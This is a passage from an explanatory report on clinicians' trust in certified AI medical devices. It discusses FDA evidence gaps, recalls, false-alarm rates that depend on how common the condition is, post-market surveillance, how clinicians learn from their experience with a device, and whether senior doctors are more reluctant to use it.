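Other counts are higher. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that the summaries for 53 of 691 devices (7.7%) mention prospective data. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 devices that found prospective validation for 148 (28%) and randomised trials for 22. The definitions and sources differ, and a prospective test of accuracy is much easier to run than a trial that measures patient outcomes. The review's title ("3 actually tested") therefore claims more than its method can support. The review does show that a clinician who starts from the FDA's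 public records will find an outcome trial for hardly any device.

Whether that should worry her depends on what the device does. Doctors accept many diagnostic tests without trials showing that they save lives, because an accurate diagnosis leads to a treatment that works. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the review did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices are worse in this respect. But testing accuracy on stored scans does not measure how the software affects the radiologist's own reading. The bleed software might find 95% of bleeds by itself and still do no good if she would have found the same ones, or do harm if it made her less careful in looking for the rest.

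### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

Clinicians could judge these questions better if the summaries described the testing in detail. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. For example, they looked for performance in different patient groups (fairness), tests at several institutions (universality) and tests with the device's intended users (usability).

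Of the 519 summaries analysed in full, 24.7% contained no evidence on any principle, and none contained evidence on all six. Evidence on robustness, such as stable results when the same test is repeated, appeared in 57.6%, evidence on universality in 33.5% and evidence on fairness in 25.0%. Only 3.5% described any way of explaining the device's outputs.

The researchers excluded the other 586 summaries because they found no relevant evidence in them. Adding these to the 128 in the final group that also lacked evidence raises the number of summaries with nothing on any of the six principles to 714 of 1,105, or about 65%.

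The FDA sees confidential documents as well as the public summary, and Salih and colleagues say that an absence of public evidence is not definitive evidence of non-compliance. Still, the missing information limits what a clinician can conclude from the certificate. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices in which only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation data, and 81.6% did not give their ages. A geriatrician who wants to know whether anyone tested a device on people over 80 will usually not find out from the FDA's summary. The Dutch clinicians who asked about training data and validation methods wanted information that regulators may hold but often do not publish.

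### Recalls after clearance

Recalls give some idea of how often certified devices turn out to have faults. The FDA uses the term "recall" for corrections, such as software fixes, as well as for product removals.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, research letter, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 79 of those recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This means that a larger share of AI device recalls came early, not that AI devices were recalled twice as often.

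The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Of the devices, 96.6% got through their first year without a recall, and 91.8% got through five years. Many were new when the researchers checked, so any later recalls had not happened yet, which pushes up the share of early ones. The survival figures allow for this and still show that first recalls were more common early on. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two.

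More than half of the recalls (109 of 182) involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. The difference shrank when they adjusted for other features, such as whether the product included hardware. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Hardware made a bigger difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software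 with equipment but only 2.1% of those that were software alone, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with the AI.

### The reports about TruDi

Incident reports are harder to interpret than recalls. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during operations on the sinuses, which lie close to the brain and major arteries. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, after the system had been on the market for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly showed the instruments in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery, and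 both have sued.

The yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, but nobody can calculate a risk from that without knowing how many operations surgeons performed with each version. Reports would also increase if use of the system grew sharply after 2021, and publicity or lawsuits can prompt people to report incidents they would once have ignored. FDA reports may be incomplete, and they are not designed to establish the cause of an accident. Reuters says it is unclear what part the AI played. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI.

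The reports are a reason to investigate, and a surgeon who relied on TruDi could reasonably have wanted to know about them, but they do not show that the AI made the operations more dangerous. They also illustrate a problem with basing trust on certification, since a device's software can change while its name stays the same.

### The same accuracy in a different hospital

Even a thoroughly tested device raises mostly false alarms where the condition is rare enough. Suppose the manufacturer of the bleed software reports a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and the regulator is satisfied that both figures are right. The share of alarms that are true is:

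(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a specialist centre where 20% of scans show a bleed, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%. In a clinic where 1% of scans do, it is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.099), or about 9%. The device's certified accuracy is the same in both places, but about ten out of 11 alarms at the clinic are false.

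Doctors may find this easier to remember as odds. An alarm from this software multiplies the odds of a bleed by 9.5, which is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (0.95 ÷ 0.10). At the centre, an alarm raises the odds from 1:4 to about 2.4:1. At the clinic, it raises them from 1:99 to about 1:10. The regulator can check the multiplier, but the starting odds depend on the hospital's patients. With these figures, false alarms outnumber true ones wherever fewer than about 9.5% of scans show a bleed.

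The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, which is often too optimistic. A specialist centre may see mostly large bleeds that are easy to find, while the few bleeds at the clinic may be small. Sensitivity would then also be lower at the clinic, and only local validation would show this.

### Is a certified device like a laboratory analyser?

The Dutch researchers' comparison with laboratory results is a good answer to the objection that doctors should not trust a device whose workings they don't understand. Doctors can reasonably act on a potassium value without being able to explain how the analyser measured it, as long as they have evidence that the result is reliable. The problem of prevalence also affects tests that don't use AI. A blood test for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms if doctors order it for everyone.

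Much of the evidence that a potassium result is reliable comes after the analyser has been certified. Before a US laboratory reports patients' results from a new analyser, it has to verify that the machine performs on site as the manufacturer claims. Staff then keep calibrating it and generally run control samples on each day of testing. If the controls fall outside set limits, they hold back patients' results. For many common tests, an outside organisation also sends samples whose values the laboratory does not know and compares the laboratory's results with those of other laboratories.

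An AI device could come with similar checks, but they would be harder to arrange. A bottle of control fluid has a known potassium level, so a technician sees at once whether the analyser is wrong. Running the bleed software on the same 50 scans every morning would reveal much less, because unaltered software will normally give the same answers even when a new scanner or a change in the patients has made it less accurate on the ward. To detect this loss of accuracy, the hospital needs recent scans of its own and a reliable diagnosis for each, which may require a second radiologist or weeks of follow-up.

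When a laboratory analyser drifts, the error tends to affect all the samples, including the controls, but an AI device may work well for most patients and badly for a particular group, such as people who have just had brain surgery. Its average performance can then look normal while that group gets poor results. The laboratory comparison therefore justifies trusting a device without understanding it as long as someone keeps checking it, and certification alone provides only part of that checking.

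### A minimum, followed by surveillance

Regulators can reply that critics ask too much of certification, which is a minimum for entering the market and is followed by surveillance once the device is on sale. Hekler and Buettner likewise describe the regulatory frameworks as minimum standards of evidence. In their account, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 keeps the barriers to initial authorisation low and strengthens monitoring afterwards. One reason to keep the barriers low is that a large trial takes years, and Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that the version under test may be obsolete by the time it ends. Higher barriers would also delay useful devices along with bad ones.

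The Epic Sepsis Model, which critics often cite, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Hekler and Buettner point out in their reply that this software was exempt from review before it went on the market. Its failure is relevant to which software regulators should examine, but it is little evidence of how well they examine the software they do review.

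How much we learn about a device after certification depends on how well its use is monitored. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain incidents to an FDA database called MAUDE, and clinicians can report them voluntarily. In the European Union, manufacturers must publish safety notices when they correct a fault. These systems work best for failures that someone notices, such as a machine that stops during an operation. If software meant to flag bleeds on scans misses a small one and the radiologist overlooks it too, the hospital may blame the radiologist and never report the software.

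Ren and colleagues' data suggest that the system has large gaps. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found no matching report for 826 of the 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled. The search may have missed some reports because it matched them by product name, and manufacturers sometimes find a fault before anyone complains. Even so, a clinician who had checked both sources would have found no warning about half of the recalled devices. Five current and former FDA scientists also told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key staff. The government department that oversees the FDA says it is looking to expand capacity.

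To link the two stages, Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Manufacturers could still bring a device to market quickly, but they would have to show how it performed there to keep selling it. A clinician could then take a renewed clearance as evidence of how the device had worked in practice, which an ordinary 510(k) clearance does not provide.

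## Does using a device build trust in it?

A clinician who uses a device learns how it performs on her own patients, which she can't learn from a certificate. Whether this raises her trust depends on how good the device is, which errors she happens to see and whether she learns the true diagnosis. Some of the Dutch clinicians said that trust grows with use. Researchers elsewhere have found that trust grew in some hospitals and clinics and fell in others, but they have rarely checked whether the change was justified. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* included 57 studies that measured trust, and only six of them compared it with how often the device was right.

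### How a clinician revises her expectation

A radiologist who reads head scans starts with some expectation of how accurate the bleed-detection software will be, perhaps based on its certificate. For each scan, she compares the software's flag, or lack of one, with her own reading. Sometimes a follow-up scan, an operation or a colleague's second look later shows whether the patient had a bleed. If the software was right more often than she expected, she trusts it more next time.

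How much a clinician changes her mind depends on how firmly she held her original expectation. Suppose she expects the software to be right 90% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen it get 18 out of 20 cases right. It then gets seven of the next ten right. Her new estimate is (18 + 7) ÷ (20 + 10), or 83%. A colleague trusts the device's certificate more, and treats it as equivalent to 180 correct cases out of 200. After the same ten cases, his estimate is (180 + 7) ÷ (200 + 10), or 89%. Both used a simple form of Bayesian updating. Which of them gave the certificate a more appropriate weight depends on how closely the tests behind it resembled their hospital's work.

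Few clinicians keep such a tally. The calculation also assumes that the radiologist knows when the software was right, and often she does not.

### The errors that clinicians don't see

If the software flags a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed, the radiologist sees from the scan within seconds that it is a false alarm. If the software misses a bleed, she will notice only if she finds it herself. If she misses it too, the patient goes home and may recover without anyone knowing about the bleed, or may turn up later at another hospital. Everyday use therefore gives clinicians much more information about false alarms than about missed disease, although a missed bleed can be fatal. This may be one reason some of the Singaporean doctors complained of false alarms but were happy to act on "normal" results.

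A clinician who judges the software only by her own reading of an image can mistake a correct detection for an error, so she cannot discover that the software is better than she is. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 professionals involved in cancer care and one expert in developing medical AI. Participants said that software sometimes detects a cancer that even several clinicians cannot see in the image, and that those clinicians therefore assume the patient is healthy.

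Agreement is a particularly poor guide to accuracy when a disease is rare. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists and the software agreed on 96.7% of scans, but software that never flagged a clot would have agreed with the radiologists on 89.5%, because they found no clot on that share of the scans.

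### Five years of software for pulmonary embolism

The preprint by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues is the largest study cited here of how clinicians change their responses to a device. It covers about 117,000 scans from eight sites of an academic health system, which introduced the FDA-cleared software between 2019 and 2022. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the reading list and displayed an alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. The radiologist had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the software mostly served as a second check.

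In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall in rejections looks like growing trust, but the study cannot show whether that trust was justified, because it measured agreement between radiologists and the software and had no independent diagnosis to check either against. Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right. They may also have stopped examining the flags critically, which would be automation bias, or the hospital's incentives may have made it safer to agree.

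The number of diagnoses does not settle the matter. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so if radiologists accepted 18 more flags in every 100 and nothing else changed, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by almost 2 percentage points. The researchers saw no clear change in that share, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so they could easily have missed a rise of this size.

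Radiologists also had few chances to find out whether they or the software had been right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the software had analysed, only 3.8% had another within 30 days. Radiologists had rejected the software's flag on the first scan for some of these patients, probably only about 26, judging by the published percentages. On the second scan, radiologist and software both found a clot in 31% of this smaller group, and neither found one in 65%. A second scan is also imperfect evidence about the first, because a clot can form between the two scans or dissolve with treatment.

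Radiologists varied widely around the average. In the software's fifth year at the hospital, the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about half of its flags, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. But the average radiologist appeared in the data for only 1.7 years of the AI period, and the people at the 95th percentile could be different each year. The gap therefore does not show that five years of experience taught some radiologists to distrust the software and others to accept nearly everything.

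Chance may explain some of the spread, including the extremes, although real differences in trust may also contribute. Half of the radiologists read 5.4 of these scans a month or fewer, which would give them about seven flags a year at most. If radiologists all trusted the software equally, and each saw four flags a year and had a 12% chance of rejecting any one of them, about 60% would reject none and about 7% would reject at least half.

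Override rates alone can't distinguish radiologists who ignore the software from those who check it closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Radiologists who inspected about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who inspected 8% and among those who inspected 45%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who inspected 8% mostly bypassed the software, while those who inspected 45% looked closely and found reasons to reject its flags.

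### When use lowers trust

Staff at a public hospital in Brisbane lost trust in a tool soon after they began to use it. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied chest CT software that the Australian regulator had approved. They conducted 43 interviews with consultant radiologists, trainees and radiographers (the staff who take the images). Sixteen took place before the launch, nine during an eight-week rollout and 18 afterwards.

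Before the software launched, one trainee thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". During the rollout, staff complained that it marked too many harmless things and produced more images than they could use. One consultant later said it had circled faeces in the bowel, and another likened it to a trainee "with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". Some staff ended up ignoring the software. Others read the scan themselves and then used the software as a second check, which suggests a clinician can find a device useful without trusting it much.

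Naicker and colleagues conclude that mistrust persisted even after the software improved. This would fit Lee and See's finding that people undervalue automation that performed badly at first. However, interviewees still reported problems with accuracy, reliability and speed in the final phase, so at least some of the continuing mistrust may have been justified. The researchers did not measure the software's accuracy. Only nine people took part in more than one phase, so the study mostly compares different people's views.

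The researchers identified 55 barriers during the rollout and 82 afterwards, but the later count came from twice as many interviews. The number of barriers per interview fell from about six to fewer than five, so these counts do not show that the staff's experience got worse over time.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found that trust in an AI model fell between the beginning and end of an experiment. Forty qualified radiographers and 54 students looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand with the model's help. They rated their trust from 0 (none) to 5 (absolute), and the average fell from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers and from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students.

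This fall in trust was reasonable, because the research model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Each participant received three at random, and had about a five in six chance of getting at least one that the model had misjudged. But the researchers never told participants the true diagnosis. Without the model's help, participants were correct only about half of the time, so they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. They may have lost trust because the model disagreed with them or because its heat maps highlighted odd places. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, and if they had lost the most trust, the true fall was larger.

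Trust can also fall too far. The review cites two studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw errors, even though the system was still performing within the expected range. If the bleed software misses 5% of bleeds, about four in ten radiologists will see at least one miss among their first ten bleeds. They may then stop using the software and never find out how good it is.

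A single error can still be informative if it is of an unexpected kind. A radiologist should expect software with a sensitivity of 95% to miss a faint bleed now and then, but has reason to ask whether something has gone wrong with the software or the scanner if it misses a large and obvious one.

### When confidence grows

Clinicians in Kenya grew more confident in an AI tool over several months. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company. The clinics' records system included a button that sent details of the visit, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. The model returned advice on matters such as diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at the start of the study and 47% eight months later.

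Penda's technology team tested the tool for safety before launch, but Obong'o and colleagues do not mention any certification as a medical device. The tool's regulatory status is therefore unclear, and the study is at best indirect evidence about AI medical devices.

The study also can't show that use alone created the confidence. In interviews, seven staff members recalled early scepticism or fear that the tool would replace them. Clinicians attributed the change to experience, but also to training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. For example, after clinicians complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, Penda introduced a shorter form of advice, which became the most popular version.

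Users rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive. A thumbs-up shows that a clinician liked the answer, but the researchers did not measure whether patients did better. Interviewees also described errors, such as the tool recommending drugs that are unavailable in Kenya and mistaking a cough syrup for an antibiotic. Some clinicians used the tool mainly for difficult cases, so their opinion of it came largely from cases in which they were unsure of the answer and would have found a plausible mistake hard to spot.

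Doctors at a South Korean hospital also came to view AI more favourably after using a certified product. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) surveyed them 16 months after the hospital introduced Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the chest X-ray software that the Singaporean clinic later used. On a scale from −50 to +50, the doctors rated the change in their view of AI devices at about +28 on average. They rated their trust in the software's results at about 65%.

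The survey took place only once, so the doctors had to recall how they had felt before. Of the hospital's 194 doctors, 123 responded and 91 completed the survey, and those who disliked the software may have been less willing to take part. The doctors' use of the software also doesn't imply that they thought it especially accurate. Only 20% gave its relative accuracy as a reason for consulting it, while 75% hoped to reduce the risk of missing something. Consulting a device for that reason can make sense even if its accuracy is modest, as long as it catches some of what the doctor overlooks and its false alarms take up little time.

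The cancer professionals in Khumalo and Alaqra's study said that scepticism fades as people see a tool's results. But they also said that some clinicians who had been nervous about using AI later became uneasy when it had not reviewed an examination. These clinicians could still do the work without AI, but they had come to depend on it. So greater comfort with a device is weak evidence that trust has become better calibrated.

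### What 60 bleeds can prove

Even a radiologist who keeps perfect records, including the true diagnosis in every case, will struggle to learn how often the software misses a bleed. Suppose she has seen 60 patients with a bleed and the software flagged them all. She may conclude that it almost never misses one, even though software that misses 5% of bleeds would have about a 4.6% chance of flagging all 60 (0.95^60).

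Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. The exact limit is the failure rate *p* that would give a 5% chance of *n* successes in a row, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 60 bleeds, the limit is 3 ÷ 60, or about 5%.

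The radiologist also has to read many scans to see that many bleeds. The table assumes that one scan in 20 shows a bleed.

| Bleeds seen, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as | Scans needed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 200 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 |

At 20 head scans a week, she would need more than a year to read 1,200. If the manufacturer updated the software in the meantime, some of her evidence would come from a version she no longer used. She would also know little about the software's accuracy in particular groups of patients. If six of the 60 bleeds were in people who had just had brain surgery, the miss rate in that group could still be as high as 39%.

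She would learn far more about false alarms from the same 1,200 scans, because 1,140 of them show no bleed. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of these, she would know the false alarm rate to within about two percentage points. Personal experience can therefore justify a fairly precise opinion of the software's false alarm rate, but only a vague one of how often it misses a bleed.

Colleagues can shorten the wait by combining their records. Twenty radiologists who each read 20 head scans a week would together read 1,200 in three weeks. Somebody would have to collect the results, establish the true diagnoses and report the findings to the staff.

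### Organised experience

A hospital can test the software before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software analyses scans from current patients, but staff do not see its output. The hospital later compares the output with the patients' diagnoses. This prevents early faults from damaging the staff's trust and prevents the software from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it.

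Naicker and colleagues recommend such trials based on their interviews and earlier guidance, but did not test whether a silent trial leads to better-calibrated trust. The Brisbane hospital had tried its software with four radiologists before the main launch, and they reported good experiences. The later complaints show how little a few favourable impressions can predict. Even a well-run silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond once they see the output.

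Local validation can take place in a silent trial or on stored scans from the hospital's own patients. The evidence that hospitals need it is stronger than the evidence that it improves trust. The model in Rainey and colleagues' experiment had performed well on test images from the same collection as its training images, but was right on only 57% of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 37% to 76%, so a hospital that validates a device on so few cases will learn little more than whether it fails badly.

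Validation can also lead a hospital to change the settings, as it did at the Singaporean clinic. The South Korean hospital kept the manufacturer's higher threshold, so a doctor who moved from there to the clinic would get more alarms from the software and have to adjust her trust in it.

After an update, clinicians may need to relearn what the software can do. A year after the South Korean hospital introduced its software, a new version could detect nine abnormalities instead of three. By then, a doctor might have had good reason to trust its results for a collapsed lung, but she had not yet seen how well it detected fluid around the lungs. Shin and colleagues report that more than 80% of the doctors preferred the new version, but the survey did not test whether it was more accurate.

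A hospital can check an update by running the old and new versions on the same stored scans with known diagnoses. This shows which answers have changed, but the hospital still needs recent scans to detect a gradual loss of accuracy. Only six of the 140 studies in the review proposed ongoing monitoring for declining performance. These proposals are evidence that researchers consider monitoring sensible, but they do not show how much it improves care or trust.

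Clinicians can learn from all this only if the hospital gives them the results. The review lists feedback about a system's performance, good explanations, and signals of how certain the system is as influences on calibrated trust. It groups these influences together, so it does not show how much effect feedback has by itself. Clinicians also need a way to report what they find. Before the launch in Brisbane, one consultant knew of no way to report problems with new systems to the people responsible for them.

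The pulmonary embolism study shows roughly how much work useful feedback would take. In every 1,000 scans, only the software found a clot on about 17, and only the radiologist found one on about 16. A second radiologist could review all 33 and tell colleagues who had been right. That review would not find clots that both had missed among the 878 scans they had both called clear. If she checked 100 of those scans and found no clot, up to about 3% of the 878 could still contain one, by the rule of three. She would have to check 300 to lower that limit to 1%.

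### Who should do the checking?

Clinicians could fairly complain that this makes them unpaid testers of a product their hospital has already bought. The review describes the "hidden work" AI creates for clinicians, such as verifying its output, dealing with false alarms and recording their reasons, and notes that measures of time saved often leave this work out. In Brisbane, a consultant held back finished reports for a few hours in case the software produced something new. Another saw little value in paying a significant amount for a tool that created more work than it saved.

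Participants in Khumalo and Alaqra's study found validation laborious, especially when different cities in the same region had to repeat it for the same tool, but they also wanted it to continue after launch. Hospitals can reduce the repetition and still keep validating if they share their results, but a result from one city is useful in another only if the patients, scanners and settings are similar enough. Participants acknowledged that it is hard to define what counts as "local".

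Manufacturers cannot do all the work of checking the software, because much of it depends on the hospital's own patients and their eventual diagnoses. But they could help pay for it, and a hospital could require this in the purchase contract. Clinical laboratories already treat quality control as part of the job and give staff time for it. A radiology department could do the same by setting aside paid hours for second readings and reviewing missed cases. Otherwise each radiologist has to check the software alone between patients, and her colleagues learn nothing from what she finds.

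## Are senior clinicians more reluctant, and do they have reason to be?

Röber and colleagues report that senior clinicians in particular "seem to be reluctant" to use new AI medical devices. They do not say how many interviewees mentioned this, or whether senior clinicians were describing themselves or younger ones were describing their bosses.

The researchers compare this reluctance with a pattern the sociologist Everett Rogers described in his work on how innovations spread. Rogers sorted people by when they adopt something new. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. Half of all adopters are therefore late by definition, and the labels don't explain why. Rogers also found no consistent link between age and time of adoption in the studies he reviewed. Calling senior clinicians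 laggards doesn't explain their reluctance, and we first need evidence that they are more reluctant.

### Age, years in practice, rank and skill

A "senior" clinician may be older, more experienced, higher in rank or more skilled at the task. Researchers often use one of these as a stand-in for another, but each suggests a different reason for reluctance. People tend to associate age with resistance to change. Only clinicians with many years in practice can remember earlier tools that failed. Rank affects who answers for a team's decisions, and skill affects how much a doctor can gain from advice.

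*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Munich that compared nine radiologists at three levels of experience. One "moderately experienced" reader and one "very experienced" reader were both between 36 and 40 years old. The "very experienced" reader had worked in radiology for nine years, which many hospitals would not consider senior.

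Long experience does not guarantee skill either. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, two radiologists assessed lung cancers, and without AI the one with 15 years of experience performed better than the one with 26.

### What surveys and experiments have found

Alblewi (2026), in *Physicians’ attitudes and perceptions toward the integration of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 132 doctors in Saudi Arabia who treat children with cancer and blood diseases. They rated 14 statements about AI from 1 to 5, and Alblewi counted a total of 43 or more as a positive attitude. Neutral answers to every statement would total 42, so a doctor could be counted as positive for scoring one point above neutral.

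| Group | Positive attitude | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 31–40 | 50 of 66 | 76% |
| Aged 41–50 | 29 of 40 | 73% |
| Aged over 50 | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Under 5 years of experience | 30 of 37 | 81% |
| 5–10 years | 32 of 42 | 76% |
| 11–15 years | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Over 15 years | 31 of 40 | 78% |
| Staff physicians | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Registrars | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Fellows | 23 of 26 | 88% |
| Associate consultants | 12 of 14 | 86% |
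| Consultants | 57 of 77 | 74% |

Attitudes hardly varied with age. They differed significantly with years of experience (p = 0.019), but the doctors with the most experience were about as positive as the newest ones. The low figure for those with 11–15 years of experience comes from 13 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 64%. Alblewi's text gives 5.1% for this group, but that is the group's share of all positive respondents.

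Attitudes also differed significantly by rank (p = 0.011). Associate consultants were more positive than registrars, but consultants were less positive than fellows, who are still in training. These comparisons also involve small groups. In addition, 69% of respondents had never worked with an AI decision support system, so the survey mostly measured expectations.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed how 24 intensive care clinicians in the United States responded to AI advice. The clinicians thought aloud as they chose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the records of real patients. In three of their four cases, software recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Seven clinicians made every decision without being influenced by the software. Twelve accepted some parts of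 its advice and rejected or delayed others. Three either accepted each recommendation completely or ignored it, and two followed at least part of the advice every time.

Sivaraman and colleagues saw no link between these patterns and seniority. Both clinicians who always followed some of the advice were attending physicians (fully qualified doctors who supervise trainees), as were five of the seven who ignored it. With such small groups, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. They also could not tell who was right to ignore the advice, because nobody knows the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues likewise found no clear link between radiologists' experience and their agreement with the pulmonary embolism software.

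More experienced doctors were less resistant to correct AI advice in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment in which primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed middle-ear infections. The researchers calculated a ratio for harmful aversion to AI, which is above 1 when clinicians tend to keep a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. It was 1.1 among students and 0.68 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. A similar ratio for automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice, was 1.4 among students and 0.9 among the most experienced doctors. The published table gives no margins of error, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the most experienced doctors appear to have been better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

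Other experiments suggest that experts rely heavily on their own judgment. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, though they relied on it more when it was right. Sivaraman and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed advice regardless of its quality. So senior clinicians may be more reluctant in some settings, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

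### Are they resisting change?

A doctor's attitude to new technology does seem to matter. In *The Willingness of Doctors to Adopt Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 450 doctors in China and looked for combinations of six factors that went with willingness to adopt AI. Expecting the system to improve their work and liking to try new technology were both essential.

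The second finding is close to circular, since people who like trying new technology will be more willing to try AI. The researchers recorded age and rank but did not include them among the six factors, so their analysis cannot show whether older doctors are less open to new tools. The first finding suggests that a doctor who refuses to use a device may simply doubt that it will help, rather than object to change.

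### How much weight should a senior doctor give to advice?

A highly skilled doctor has less to gain from a second opinion. Suppose that a doctor and a device each estimate the volume of a bleed in the brain. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The doctor combines the two estimates, giving the device's estimate a weight *w* and her own the remaining 1 − *w*. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation (SD), which measures how large the errors typically are. For the combined estimate, the error variance is:

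(1 − *w*)² × own error variance + *w*² × device error variance

This is smallest when:

*w* = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + device error variance)

Suppose a device's errors have a standard deviation (SD) of 2 ml. A junior doctor whose errors have an SD of 4 ml should give the device's estimate a weight of 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.8. A senior doctor whose errors have an SD of 2 ml should give it a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5. If the device estimates 20 ml and each doctor estimates 30 ml, the junior should settle on 22 ml and the senior on 25 ml.

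Both become more accurate, with the junior's SD falling from 4 to about 1.8 ml and the senior's from 2 to about 1.4 ml. The senior therefore has good reason to change her mind less than the junior, but no reason to ignore the device. Even if she mistakenly gave it the junior's weight of 0.8, her SD would be about 1.6 ml, still better than working alone.

These results depend on the assumptions. If the device overestimated by an average of 3 ml at this hospital and nobody corrected for it, the best weights would fall to about 0.55 for the junior and 0.24 for the senior. The device's errors may also be correlated with the doctor's, because developers often train devices on scans labelled by experienced radiologists. If the correlation were 0.5 for the senior, her best weight would still be 0.5, but her SD would fall only to about 1.7 ml. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates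 as equally harmful, and it requires the doctor to know how accurate she and the device are, though few doctors have measured even their own accuracy.

A doctor may also have information that the device lacks. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example with an ultrasound scan. A doctor who has this information can reasonably give the software less weight.

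Five participants, mostly the more experienced ones, judged the software by whether it agreed with their own practice. They believed it had learned from clinicians less skilled than themselves. Some may have been right about that, but a clinician who accepts advice only when it matches her own view can't use it to correct her mistakes.

### Does experience predict who benefits?

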